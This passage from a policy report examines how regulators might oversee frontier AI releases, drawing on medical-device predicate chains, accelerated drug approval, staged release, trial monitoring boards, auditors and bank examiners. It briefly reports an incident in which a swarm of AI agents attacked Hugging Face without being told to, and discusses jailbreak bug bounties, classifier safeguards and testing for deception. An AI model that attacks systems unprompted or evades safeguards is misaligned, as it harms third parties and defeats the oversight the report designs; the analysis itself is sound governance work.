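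These rules also limit cumulative drift. The manufacturer compares a changed device with what it reported at the first certification, so ten small losses of performance count as one large loss. The changed device must still meet the minimum rules. A manufacturer also can't use Class III for a device that already has Class II changes, so the two kinds of leniency can't be combined.

An AI regulator could sort updates in a similar way. A new interface or a cheaper way to run the same model would need no filing if the model's dangerous abilities and safeguards stayed as the developer had reported them. An update that raised the model's success rate on the dangerous task but kept it below a fixed limit would need test results and an acknowledgement. Anything above the limit would need a full review.

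This approach is harder to apply to AI than to radio equipment because nobody has a complete list of the ways a general-purpose model can do harm. Frequency, power and signal type cover most of the ways a transmitter can interfere with others, and a laboratory can measure them precisely. An update to a model could leave every test result unchanged and still add a dangerous ability that the tests don't cover, so the regulator would need to add new tests regularly and run them on older models too.

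### The artificial hip and its ancestors

US law divides medical devices into three classes by risk. Since 1976, it has let manufacturers bring many of them to market by showing that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, called the predicate. This pathway is known as 510(k), after a section of the law. Congress meant the riskiest class to go through premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence, and allowed these devices to use 510(k) only temporarily. In 1990 Congress told the FDA to schedule the end of this arrangement, but in December 2012, 19 types of high-risk device could still use 510(k).

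One of them was the metal-on-metal hip, an artificial joint in which a metal ball moves against a metal socket. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the history of one such product, DePuy's ASR XL. The FDA cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study. By September, Australia's joint registry was reporting a high rate of repeat surgery. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales reported that surgeons had replaced about 13% of the implants within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements combined. DePuy withdrew the product in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and recalled it worldwide in 2010.

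The ASR XL's predicates had predicates of their own, and Ardaugh and colleagues traced the chain back more than five decades, through 95 different devices, including 52 versions of the socket part. Many of these had never been assessed for safety and effectiveness, and doctors had stopped using some because they worked poorly. A clearance meant only that the FDA considered a device at least as safe and effective as its predicate.

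Small differences can compound along a chain like this. Suppose each new hip fails 5% more often than its predicate, for example 2.1% of the time instead of 2%. A reviewer would need a huge trial to notice the difference. After twenty steps, the failure rate would be about 2.7 times the original (1.05^20).

Two other features weakened the pathway further. A manufacturer could claim equivalence to pieces of several earlier devices, even if nobody had tested those pieces together. This would be especially risky for AI, because a developer might show that its new model is no better at hacking than one earlier model and no better at working unsupervised than another, but the danger could come from having both abilities at once. As UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) points out, manufacturers could also use a recalled device as a predicate,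 unless the FDA had ordered it off the market or a court had ruled against it. Under the same rule, an AI developer could quietly withdraw a troublesome model and still use it as the standard for the next.

The hip is only partly a case of drift. The missing clinical trial probably mattered at least as much as the chain of earlier devices, since a trial of the ASR XL itself might have revealed the problem however long that chain was. But the chain explains how a high-risk device could look familiar enough to need no trial.

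### Drift in medical software

Chains of comparison can also lead to a quite different kind of product. Researchers call this predicate creep. *Left to Their Own Devices* describes a test, cleared in 2008, that identifies where in the body a tumour started. Its predicate was software from 2005 that helps diagnose autoimmune disorders, and that software's predicate was a 1995 kit for detecting illegal drugs. The comparisons were based on the fact that all three products use a computer to compare a sample with a database.

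Newer AI devices are cleared in a way that could let small changes add up. Almarie and colleagues found that 159 of the 168 AI-enabled devices from 2024 were cleared through 510(k). Of the 141 different predicates they relied on, 50 did not use machine learning. The typical predicate had been on the market for 2.2 years, and at that pace a chain of five clearances would take about eleven years. The researchers didn't study whether patients were harmed, and a short chain of similar radiology tools may be safe. But they warn that mixing predicates with and without machine learning could make it harder to trace safety problems through related products.

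In *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023) suggest looking for drift by comparing the FDA's product codes and classifications along a chain of devices, and they tried this on a surgical robot. An AI regulator could similarly record, for each release, which model its developer compared it with and when anyone last reviewed one of its ancestors in full.

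### The case for and against comparison

The Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, examined the 510(k) pathway at the FDA's request and reported in 2011. It concluded that similarity to an earlier device can't establish safety when nobody established the safety of the earlier one. It advised the FDA to replace the pathway instead of repairing it, but the FDA kept it.

The Institute did not claim that devices already on the market were unsafe, and defenders of the pathway point to those devices' safety record. The law professor Ralph Hall found in 2010 that over 99.5% of the 510(k) submissions he assessed had not led to the most serious type of recall. Comparison is also faster. In Almarie and colleagues' data, the typical 510(k) clearance took 151 days, against 372 for the FDA's separate process for new types of device with low or moderate risk. If every improved thermometer needed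 a clinical trial, patients would wait years for small gains.

This is a good defence for products of moderate risk, but it doesn't transfer well to frontier models. Recall figures include only failures that somebody notices, and it took foreign registries to notice the ASR XL's failures, after surgeons had already implanted the device. The acceptable failure rate is also much lower for frontier models. If eight developers released a total of 32 models a year, as in the earlier example, and 0.5% of them failed seriously, there would be a serious failure about every six years, which might be tolerable for recalls of moderately risky devices but not for catastrophes.

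### A fixed baseline

Congress took some precautions against drift when it authorised change control plans. Under the U.S. Code, a manufacturer that uses a device with such a plan as a predicate must use the version the FDA cleared, without any changes made under the plan. Updates the FDA hasn't examined therefore can't become the standard for the next product. This protection lasts until the FDA clears the changed version through a new application, when that version can also serve as a predicate.

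The running example shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Suppose a rule exempts any model that scores no more than 5 points above the baseline, and today's model, which reviewers have fully examined, scores 100.

| Months from now | Index | Gain over previous release | Gain over last fully reviewed model | Full review with a fixed baseline? | Success on the dangerous task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
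| 3 | 103 | 3 | 3 | No | 5% |
| 6 | 106 | 3 | 6 | Yes | 12% |
| 9 | 109 | 3 | 3 | No | 27% |
| 12 | 112 | 3 | 6 | Yes | 50% |
| 15 | 115 | 3 | 3 | No | 73% |
| 18 | 118 | 3 | 6 | Yes | 88% |
| 21 | 121 | 3 | 3 | No | 95% |
| 24 | 124 | 3 | 6 | Yes | 98% |

If the rule compares each release with the previous one, the gain is always 3 points and the rule never triggers. After two years, 24 points of improvement have gone unreviewed. If the rule instead compares each release with the last fully reviewed model, it triggers every six months, and no exempt model is ever more than 5 points above one that reviewers have examined. A developer also can't avoid review by splitting a large improvement into several small releases.

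With eight developers, this means 16 full reviews a year instead of 32. The workload also rises with the growth rate. At 6 points a year, each developer would need one full review a year, and at 24 points a year every release would need one.

The saving depends on fast reviews, though. If a review takes six months, then at month 9 the last model with a finished review is still the original one at 100, and the new model is 9 points above it. The developer has to either submit the new model for full review too or hold it until month 12, when approval of the month 6 model raises the baseline to 106.

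Noisy scores make the trigger unreliable. With the random error assumed earlier, the measured gap between two models has a standard deviation of about 4.2 points. A model that is really 6 points above the baseline would go unreviewed 41% of the time, and one really 3 points above would trigger an unnecessary review 32% of the time. A simple backstop is to require a full review of at least every second release, whatever the scores.

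A limit in index points can also miss a large rise in a dangerous capability. The exempt model at month 15 is only 3 points above the last reviewed one, but its success rate on the dangerous task is 73%, up from 50%. A second rule could require a full review whenever that rate has risen by more than 5 percentage points since the last full review. It would trigger at every release from month 6 to month 21, but not at month 24, when the rate is close to its ceiling. Using both rules requires more reviews, but the extra ones come while the success rate is rising fastest.

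Even a baseline that stays fixed between full reviews moves up after each one. If reviewers only ask whether a model is acceptable compared with the last one they approved, they will recreate the chain of hip implant approvals in steps of 6 points. In a full review, they therefore have to judge whether the model itself is safe, using limits that don't rise as frontier models become more capable.

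### A change plan for a general-purpose model

Regulators have little direct experience to draw on. The Congressional Research Service counted about 1,450 authorised AI-enabled devices in June 2026, apparently none of them generative. The EU's AI Act offers a partial precedent. If the maker of a high-risk system defines future changes at the first assessment, those changes don't require a new one. But as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes, the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be.

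Steady growth lets a developer include some of this detail in its plan. In the running example, a developer seeking approval for the model that scores 100 can forecast that the next one will score about 103 and succeed at the dangerous task about 5% of the time. Its plan could allow the release of a model that scores up to 105 and succeeds less than 10% of the time. If the forecast is right, 200 attempts should produce about 10 successes, enough to put the true rate between roughly 2% and 9%. If the model scores 103 but succeeds 15% of the time, the forecast was wrong about the dangerous task, and the model needs a full review even though its score is within the limit.

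The same approach works for several common changes:

| Planned change | What the plan can settle in advance | What would still need a full review |
|---|---|---|
| Further training with the same methods | The highest permitted score, and a limit for each known danger | Any result above those limits |
| A smaller, cheaper version | Tests that it refuses dangerous requests as reliably as the original | A price so low that attackers can afford thousands of attempts |
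| Improved safeguards | The attacks they must withstand, including all the old ones | Removal of a safeguard the last review relied on |
| Longer unsupervised work | The maximum number of hours, and how people can stop it | Removal of the time limit |
| A new tool, such as a web browser | The tool, and what the model may do with it | Access to systems the plan doesn't name |

A plan can't include a test for an ability nobody has thought of. It also can't cover everything customers do with a model, since they may connect it to software that didn't exist when the regulator approved the plan. The FDA keeps its task manageable by holding each device to its intended use, but a general-purpose model has no such narrow use. Part of every test budget should therefore fund open-ended searches by experts, and a plan should lapse if they find a serious ability it doesn't cover.

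A new base model, trained from scratch with new methods, is the hardest case. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that an FDA plan is not general permission to replace one model with another. The case for this limit is even stronger for frontier AI, because two models with the same score can differ in abilities and behavior. Change plans should therefore exclude new base models. They should also exclude any release of a model's weights, because it can't be undone.

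These exclusions would reduce the number of releases a plan could cover, and developers may decide that a plan isn't worth the trouble, as most device makers apparently have. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* points out that makers of innovative AI often can't anticipate their changes when they apply. Frontier developers also change direction quickly and won't want competitors to learn their plans. A regulator could keep the technical details confidential and limit each plan to the next release or two, because developers can say little about what they will build much beyond that.

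## Releasing in stages and learning after release

Under an approval gate or a change control plan, reviewers judge a model before the public can use it. But some dangers appear only when many people use the model in ways its testers never tried. Staged release gives more people access to a model only as evidence grows that it is safe, so if the model turns out to be dangerous, few people will have it.

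A designer has to decide who gets access at each stage, what evidence is required to move to the next, how long a stage lasts, and how to reverse a release. The choice of first users is a compromise. A random 1% of customers would be fairly representative of the rest, but would include some attackers. Vetted security teams are much safer, but their good conduct is weak evidence of what attackers would do.

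### How much a clean record proves

Suppose people use a model n times and nothing harmful happens. If each use independently had a probability p of causing harm, then

chance of a clean record = (1 − p)^n

The chance of seeing n clean uses in a row falls to 5% when the true failure rate p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n clean uses, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 3 million clean uses, for example, it is below about one in a million.

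Even a low rate could mean many harmful events in the next stage, because it will be larger. If it has k times as many uses, the possible number of harmful events is (3/n) × kn = 3k. The growth factor between stages therefore matters more than the number of uses in a stage. The table shows ways to grow from 1,000 uses to a billion in two-week stages, counting only the latest stage as evidence.

| Growth at each step | Harmful events still possible in the next stage | Limited stages before full release | Time before full release |
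|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 | 20 | 40 weeks |
| 10 times | 30 | 6 | 12 weeks |
| 100 times | 300 | 3 | 6 weeks |
| 1,000 times | 3,000 | 2 | 4 weeks |

In the running example, with tenfold steps, each model would reach the general public just before its successor was ready. With doublings, three newer models would already be ready by the time each one reached the public.

The 3/n rule also assumes that somebody notices every harmful event. If monitoring catches only one in ten, the limit is 30/n. Each stage must last long enough for harm to be discovered. If companies typically discover a break-in two months after it happens, a two-week stage will appear safe however many people take part.

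### Trial phases and early approval of drugs

Drug companies have released products in stages for decades. Phase 1 trials usually involve a few dozen volunteers, phase 2 up to a few hundred patients, and phase 3 hundreds or thousands. But The Hospitalist reports that most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If none of 1,000 patients has a particular side effect, it could still affect up to 3 in 1,000 people, or up to 3,000 if a million took the drug.

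Regulators therefore keep learning after approval. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 71 (32%) later had a safety problem that led to a withdrawal, a new black-box warning or an official safety communication. The first such action came a median of 4.2 years after approval, long after a six-month trial would have ended. Only three of the actions were withdrawals, and the rest gave doctors and patients new information about a drug's risks.

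For serious diseases, the FDA can also approve a drug before the usual evidence is complete. Under accelerated approval, which dates from 1992, a company may rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measure such as tumour shrinkage that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company then has to run a trial to confirm the benefit. The FDA converts the approval to a regular one if the trial succeeds and can withdraw it if the trial fails.

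The confirming evidence has often been weak. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval more than five years earlier. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 (43%). Yet the FDA had converted 29 (63%) to regular approval, so at least nine conversions lacked evidence of either benefit. It had withdrawn approval for ten (22%), and seven (15%) were still undecided after a median of 6.3 years.

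These percentages are most useful as a warning about what happens to promised evidence once a product is on sale. They measure benefit, so they don't predict how often an AI model released early would prove harmful. Many conversions relied on another surrogate, such as the time before a tumour grew again, and one went ahead despite a negative trial. In AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), Edward Cliff, who co-wrote the study, said the FDA gives up significant leverage at conversion because it then becomes harder to get further trials finished or to withdraw the drug. General release of an AI model could weaken a regulator's leverage in the same way, since by then millions of customers would object to losing the model.

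Early access also did a lot of good, though unevenly. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimated that about 179,000 older Americans received cancer drugs between accelerated approval and a final decision, and that they gained about 76,000 years of life in total. Three approvals accounted for 68% of the gain, and more than half of the patients received drugs with no proven survival benefit. If the FDA had made everyone wait for full evidence, it would have withheld the three most beneficial treatments during that period along with the ones that failed.

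Congress tried to fix the late trials in December 2022. It let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before accelerated approval, set milestones for the trial, and withdraw approval faster if the company doesn't pursue the trial diligently. Companies must also report progress about every 180 days. The FDA's draft guidance *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) says "under way" generally means that patients have started to enrol and that there is a credible completion date. Starting before approval matters because once a drug is on the market, patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo. An AI study has a similar problem after general release, when it becomes hard to find a comparison group that doesn't have the model.

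Some evidence suggests that starting confirmatory trials early helps. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025) found in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* that converting from accelerated to full approval took a median of 2.8 years if the confirmatory trial was already running when the drug received accelerated approval, and 5.6 years if it wasn't. Companies may start trials sooner for their most promising drugs, which could explain part of the gap. Tibau and colleagues also found that the most beneficial drugs tended to complete their trials soonest, and they advise doctors to treat a long delay as a warning sign. An AI regulator could do the same by automatically closing a release stage if the promised evidence is late.

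Safety problems are also common after accelerated approval. In *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026) found that the FDA later took safety action on 36 of 52 new cancer drugs (69%), at a median of 2.2 years. The share was 92% for drugs whose required follow-up trial included a safety analysis and 62% for the rest. The analyses may have uncovered more problems, or the FDA may have asked for them when it already suspected a problem.

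### Adaptive licensing

In 2012, Hans-Georg Eichler of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and his colleagues proposed making the whole licensing process gradual. Under adaptive licensing, a regulator first approves a drug for the patients who stand to gain the most relative to the risk. It collects data on how they fare, then widens or narrows the licence at planned points. Eichler and his colleagues contrast this with what a former FDA official called the "magic moment", when an unproven drug officially becomes safe and effective overnight.

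IRGC's *Improving Risk Regulation* (2015) explains that a drug's expected benefits should still outweigh its expected risks at every stage. The regulator accepts more uncertainty at first, and the company has to reduce it on an agreed schedule. The regulator also has to control who gets the drug, monitor the results, and be politically willing to restrict or withdraw it. Under accelerated approval, regulators have often lacked that willingness.

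The EMA piloted a version of adaptive licensing from 2014 to 2016. *Biomodifying the ‘natural’* recounts criticism that the agency had exceeded its democratic mandate, because the European Parliament had already rejected a similar expansion of conditional approvals. The scheme that followed was much more modest. Nicotera, Sferrazza and colleagues (2019), in *The Iterative Development of Medicines Through the European Medicine Agency's Adaptive Pathway*, describe it as an early discussion among companies, regulators, patients and the bodies that assess value for money, rather than a new kind of licence. Full adaptive licensing therefore has little track record, and an AI regulator would need clear authority from the legislature to use it.

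### From GPT-2 to Mythos

OpenAI made an early attempt at staged release with GPT-2 in 2019. In February it published a version with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and held back the full version with 1.5 billion. It published two intermediate sizes in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Each stage released a stronger model to everyone, so the earlier stages gave only indirect evidence about the last. Because OpenAI published the weights each time, it could have stopped at any stage but couldn't have withdrawn the models it had already released.

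Anthropic took a different approach with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, limiting access because of the model's hacking abilities. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reports that the first users were a consortium of technology companies in a programme called Project Glasswing. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) says priority went to internet-critical businesses and open-source maintainers. These users could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. A random sample of customers would have revealed more about misuse, but would not have given defenders this head start.

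On 2 June, Anthropic announced an expansion to about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements, according to 9to5Mac (2026). Within days, it released the next version to everyone as Claude Fable 5 and only to Glasswing partners as Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. In Fable, separate AI systems called classifiers flag requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities into a competitor. The weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

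Anthropic's published case for this wider release relied mainly on tests of the new safeguards. Outside testers in a bug bounty had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of request. If discoveries come at a constant rate per hour, the 3/n rule puts that rate below about one per 330 hours, so attackers who together spent 100,000 hours could find up to 300. Anthropic acknowledged that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible, and that the UK's AI Security Institute had already made progress towards one. It aimed to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough that they could be detected before attackers could use them at scale.

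Monitoring is therefore part of this release plan. Anthropic began requiring all traffic on models of this class to be kept for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. That should help with attacks noticed within a month, but if a victim discovers a break-in two months later, the relevant records will usually be gone.

### Reversing a release

On 12 June, days after the Fable release, the government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said that the government's letter gave no specific details of the danger, but that the company understood officials believed they knew of a way to bypass the safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to *Redeploying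 Fable 5* (2026).

The models returned in stages. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. Access to Fable resumed worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that both models came back with extra limits to address the government's concerns.

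The episode is good evidence that a developer can reverse the release of a hosted model within hours. But an unplanned reversal can be crude. Defenders lost access along with everyone else because Anthropic had no way to apply the order more narrowly. A better plan would define several more limited restrictions in advance, along with the trigger for each, such as sending more types of request to an older model, limiting access to the previous group of users, or suspending only new accounts. Anthropic said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity, which could provide such a trigger.

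As of November 2026, the restricted tier remains. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes programmes that let security teams and life scientists apply for access, while everyone else uses Fable 5.2. Mythos and Fable now resemble prescription and over-the-counter medicines more than successive phases of a trial. Permanent tiers make sense for abilities that are useful to a few experts and dangerous in general use, but they depend on how users are vetted and on the safeguards in the public version.

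### Where stages cannot help

Staged release works poorly for models with public weights, because the developer can neither recall them nor monitor how people use them. A developer could first offer the model as a hosted service and publish the weights only if that goes well. This would reveal some problems, but only in a version with its safeguards on. Before publication, testers should also try the model with the safeguards removed and after further training for harmful tasks. The evidence for publishing has to be strong enough to justify an irreversible decision.

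Stages that begin with outside customers also leave out use inside the company. If a developer in the standing example uses each model internally for three months, its staff have the strongest model for a whole release cycle before the first stage opens, perhaps with fewer safeguards. The developer could treat internal use as a separate stage, giving the model to a few teams first, limiting which systems it can access, and allowing wider use depending on the results. The June order covered some of Anthropic's own staff, so a government can regulate internal access, although that order was based on people's nationality rather than what they were doing with the model.

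Even this would not stop theft, so protection against it has to be in place before training produces a dangerous model.

### Evidence about superseded models

Follow-up studies take time, and frontier models are replaced quickly. Suppose researchers in the standing example begin a twelve-month study of today's model, which scores 100. By the time they report, its developer has released four newer models, the latest of which scores 112. Real models have been released at a similar pace. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Fable 5.2 followed in November, so a year-long study begun when Fable 5 came out would be two models behind before it was half finished.

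The old evidence still has some value, which can be roughly estimated from the success rates. Suppose 30,000 uses of today's model cause no harm, which puts the rate of harm below 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that the same share of users attempts the dangerous task with each new model, and that every success does harm. The highest rate of harm consistent with the evidence then rises in proportion to the model's success rate on that task.

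| Months from now | Index | Success on the dangerous task | Highest likely rate of harm, per 10,000 uses | Clean uses of the new model that would prove as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2% | 1 | 30,000 |
| 3 | 103 | 5% | 2.6 | 11,000 |
| 6 | 106 | 12% | 6.6 | 4,500 |
| 9 | 109 | 27% | 15 | 2,000 |
| 12 | 112 | 50% | 28 | 1,100 |

After a year, the 30,000 clean uses provide only as much evidence as about 1,100 uses of the latest model, a number a popular model could reach within minutes. A short new release stage is therefore better evidence than a large old study for harms that show up quickly. But no quick test can replace long observation for slow harms, such as growing dependence on a model or break-ins that victims discover late.

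Evidence that a model is harmful generally applies to later models better than evidence that it is safe. If criminals used today's model to break into hospital computer systems, they will probably be able to do so with a stronger one unless its safeguards are better. But even if they tried and failed with today's model, they may succeed with the next. The reverse can hold for harms that come from a model's mistakes. If a model seldom gives dangerous medical advice, later versions will probably do so even less often, though people may also check their advice less.

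Evidence about people often stays valid longer than evidence about models. The share of users who attempt misuse, the time victims take to notice, and the speed at which software companies fix flaws may change more slowly than the index. If researchers measure these and report them separately from the model's success rate, an overseer can put the new model's rate into the old calculation, as in the table. But a much stronger model may attract more attackers, so the overseer would need to keep checking the share of users who attempt misuse.

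Evidence about one model applies better to another version of the same base model than to a new base model, which needs more fresh evidence. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 for misaligned behaviour, such as deception, and inferred that Fable 5 would behave similarly because the two share a base model. That inference is reasonable for general tendencies, but tests of Mythos 5 reveal little about Fable 5's additional safeguards.

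Drug regulators face a related problem when follow-up trials test a different use of a drug. Liu and colleagues found that 30 of 48 conversions to regular approval were for a different use from the original one, often an earlier stage of treatment. Cliff warned, according to AACR, that testing a drug in different patients can leave the original question unanswered, especially if the new trial fails. Similarly, an AI developer might present good results from a new model as the follow-up it promised on an old model that some customers still use.

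A single study that follows a line of models would suit steady capability growth better than separate studies of each model. Researchers would recruit users of every new release, keep following the earlier groups, and report each quarter. They would start before the first wide release, as the 2022 drug reform encourages, while there were still people without access to compare with users. If they found a harm in one model, the regulator could presume that later models in the line share it until the developer shows otherwise.

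## Choosing who reviews: boards, auditors and resident examiners

Approval gates, change control plans and staged releases all produce evidence that somebody has to judge. A regulator could give that job to a board that meets at fixed points, to an auditor hired for each assessment, or to resident examiners who work inside the company all year. AI companies call resident examiners "embedded evaluators" when they come from outside groups instead of the government.

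| | Board | Auditor | Resident examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Whatever the developer sends before a meeting | Documents, models and interviews within an agreed scope | Internal data and staff, all year |
| Independence | Strong, because members rarely deal with the company | Weak if the developer chooses and pays the auditor | Can weaken as examiners get to know the staff |
| Power to stop a release | Strong if the developer must follow rules fixed in advance | None, unless a law or contract requires a clean audit | Usually none, but they can warn somebody who has it |
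| Fit with a release every three months | Good if meetings match releases | Poor if every assessment starts from scratch | Good, because knowledge carries over |

### Boards and stopping rules

Drug trials have the best-developed boards. In many large trials, the patients, their doctors and the company don't know who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo, because knowing could bias what they do and report. A data monitoring board, made up of a few outside doctors and statisticians, therefore has to check whether the drug is killing people. The board privately compares patients on the drug with those on the placebo and advises the company to continue, change or stop the trial. Its charter sets the meeting schedule and stopping rules before anyone has seen results, which makes the rules hard to bend later.

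The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested drugs that American doctors already prescribed widely to patients with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. In April 1989 the researchers stopped giving two of the drugs, on the board's advice. Of the 730 patients taking them, 56 had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo. An individual doctor could hardly have noticed the difference, because each doctor treated only a few of the patients and didn't know which ones were taking the drugs.

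A board that looks at the data often enough will eventually see a difference that is due to luck. Suppose a drug does nothing, and the board stops the trial whenever the groups differ by more than chance would produce 5% of the time. With one look, the board has a 5% chance of stopping wrongly. With five evenly spaced looks it has about a 14% chance, and with ten about 19%. Statisticians therefore demand stronger evidence at each look, so that the total risk stays at 5%. Two classic schemes divide up that risk differently:

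| Look | Pocock: stop if chance alone would produce the difference less than | O'Brien–Fleming: stop if chance alone would produce the difference less than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% of the time | 0.0005% of the time |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 4.1% |

Under the O'Brien–Fleming rule, a board needs very strong evidence to stop a trial early, but only about the usual amount at the final analysis. Boards often accept weaker evidence to stop for harm than for benefit.

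An AI board could monitor a staged release in much the same way, and close a stage after a set number of confirmed break-ins. Repeated testing before release creates the opposite danger, because each retest gives a bad model another chance to pass. If a model that should fail has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a developer allowed five fresh tests has a 23% chance of getting it approved. The board would have to limit attempts or raise the pass mark each time.

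Steady growth makes such rules easier to write, since the board can roughly forecast what the next model will do. But an AI board usually has no comparison group and it learns only what the developer reports, whereas a clinical trial board compares two similar groups of patients and counts clear outcomes such as deaths.

### Auditors hired for one assessment

An auditor checks particular claims and then leaves. The value of the report depends on what the auditor could see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make this explicit. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole organisation, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions.

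Level 1 is the best of current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for all frontier AI. They want the leading developers to reach level 2 soon, which requires auditors to see more non-public information and rely less on company statements. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Several of the paper's contributors work for groups that would carry out such audits, but they are frank about how little current audits can establish.

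A May 2026 review shows what an auditor can do with modest access. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) found the evidence for this inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, and METR criticised the survey's small sample and wording. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

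That review was useful but late. By May, Anthropic had already given selected companies the stronger Claude Mythos Preview. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit findings should expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold, and that new releases and serious incidents should trigger fresh reviews. In the running example, the earlier 5-point limit for small changes would make an audit expire at every second release.

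Auditors can also review companies on a schedule instead of waiting for a release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one four-week period. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. A review like this can cover a model that the company never releases.

Money is the usual threat to an auditor's independence, because an auditor who needs the next contract has a reason to go easy on the client. Fees create a similar problem for drug regulators. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms that stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and a body that audits the auditors. They also call for payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

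### What bank examiners achieve

The largest American banks have government examiners assigned to them all year. Research on banks provides good evidence that supervision reduces risk, but weaker evidence on whether examiners should be resident.

Examiners spend more time on troubled banks, so a simple comparison would make supervision look harmful. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) avoids this problem by matching similar banks from different Federal Reserve districts, of which there are twelve. Each district's supervisors give extra attention to its largest banks, so a bank that ranks near the top of its district gets more of their time than an equally large bank in a district with many larger ones. The banks that ranked higher locally held less risky loans, had less volatile results and suffered less in industry downturns, but they didn't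 grow more slowly or earn less.

In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) studied a sudden loss of supervision. In 1983 the regional supervisor of savings and loan associations for Texas and four nearby states moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas. Only 11 of its 48 supervisory staff moved with it, and examinations fell by about a third over the next two years. Associations in the region then took more risks than similar ones elsewhere, and more of them failed. Because the move was unrelated to the associations' condition, this is strong evidence that losing examiners caused the extra risk, although the Texas property boom and bust complicates the comparison.

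Both studies measure the amount of supervision, and neither compares resident examiners with visiting ones. Much of the evidence against residency comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had done so little to prevent the 2008 crisis. Beim interviewed staff and reported in 2009 that examiners deferred too much to the banks, hesitated to follow up problems, and feared contradicting their own superiors. One told him that capture, in which examiners come to see things the bank's way, had happened within weeks. These interviews took place at one institution after a disaster, so they can't establish how common capture is. But capture would be hard to detect any other way, because an examiner might file few complaints either because they are captured or because the bank is safe.

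Finding problems is also only half the job, as the failure of Silicon Valley Bank showed.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) cites bank supervisors as a precedent for embedding evaluators in AI companies. He wants the evaluators to check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both the training process and the finished models. One of his reasons was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final model could not have caught that incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Much of the risk also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model.

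Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six people from METR were getting employee-like access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

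OpenAI followed on 16 November with four groups, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls embedded assessors:

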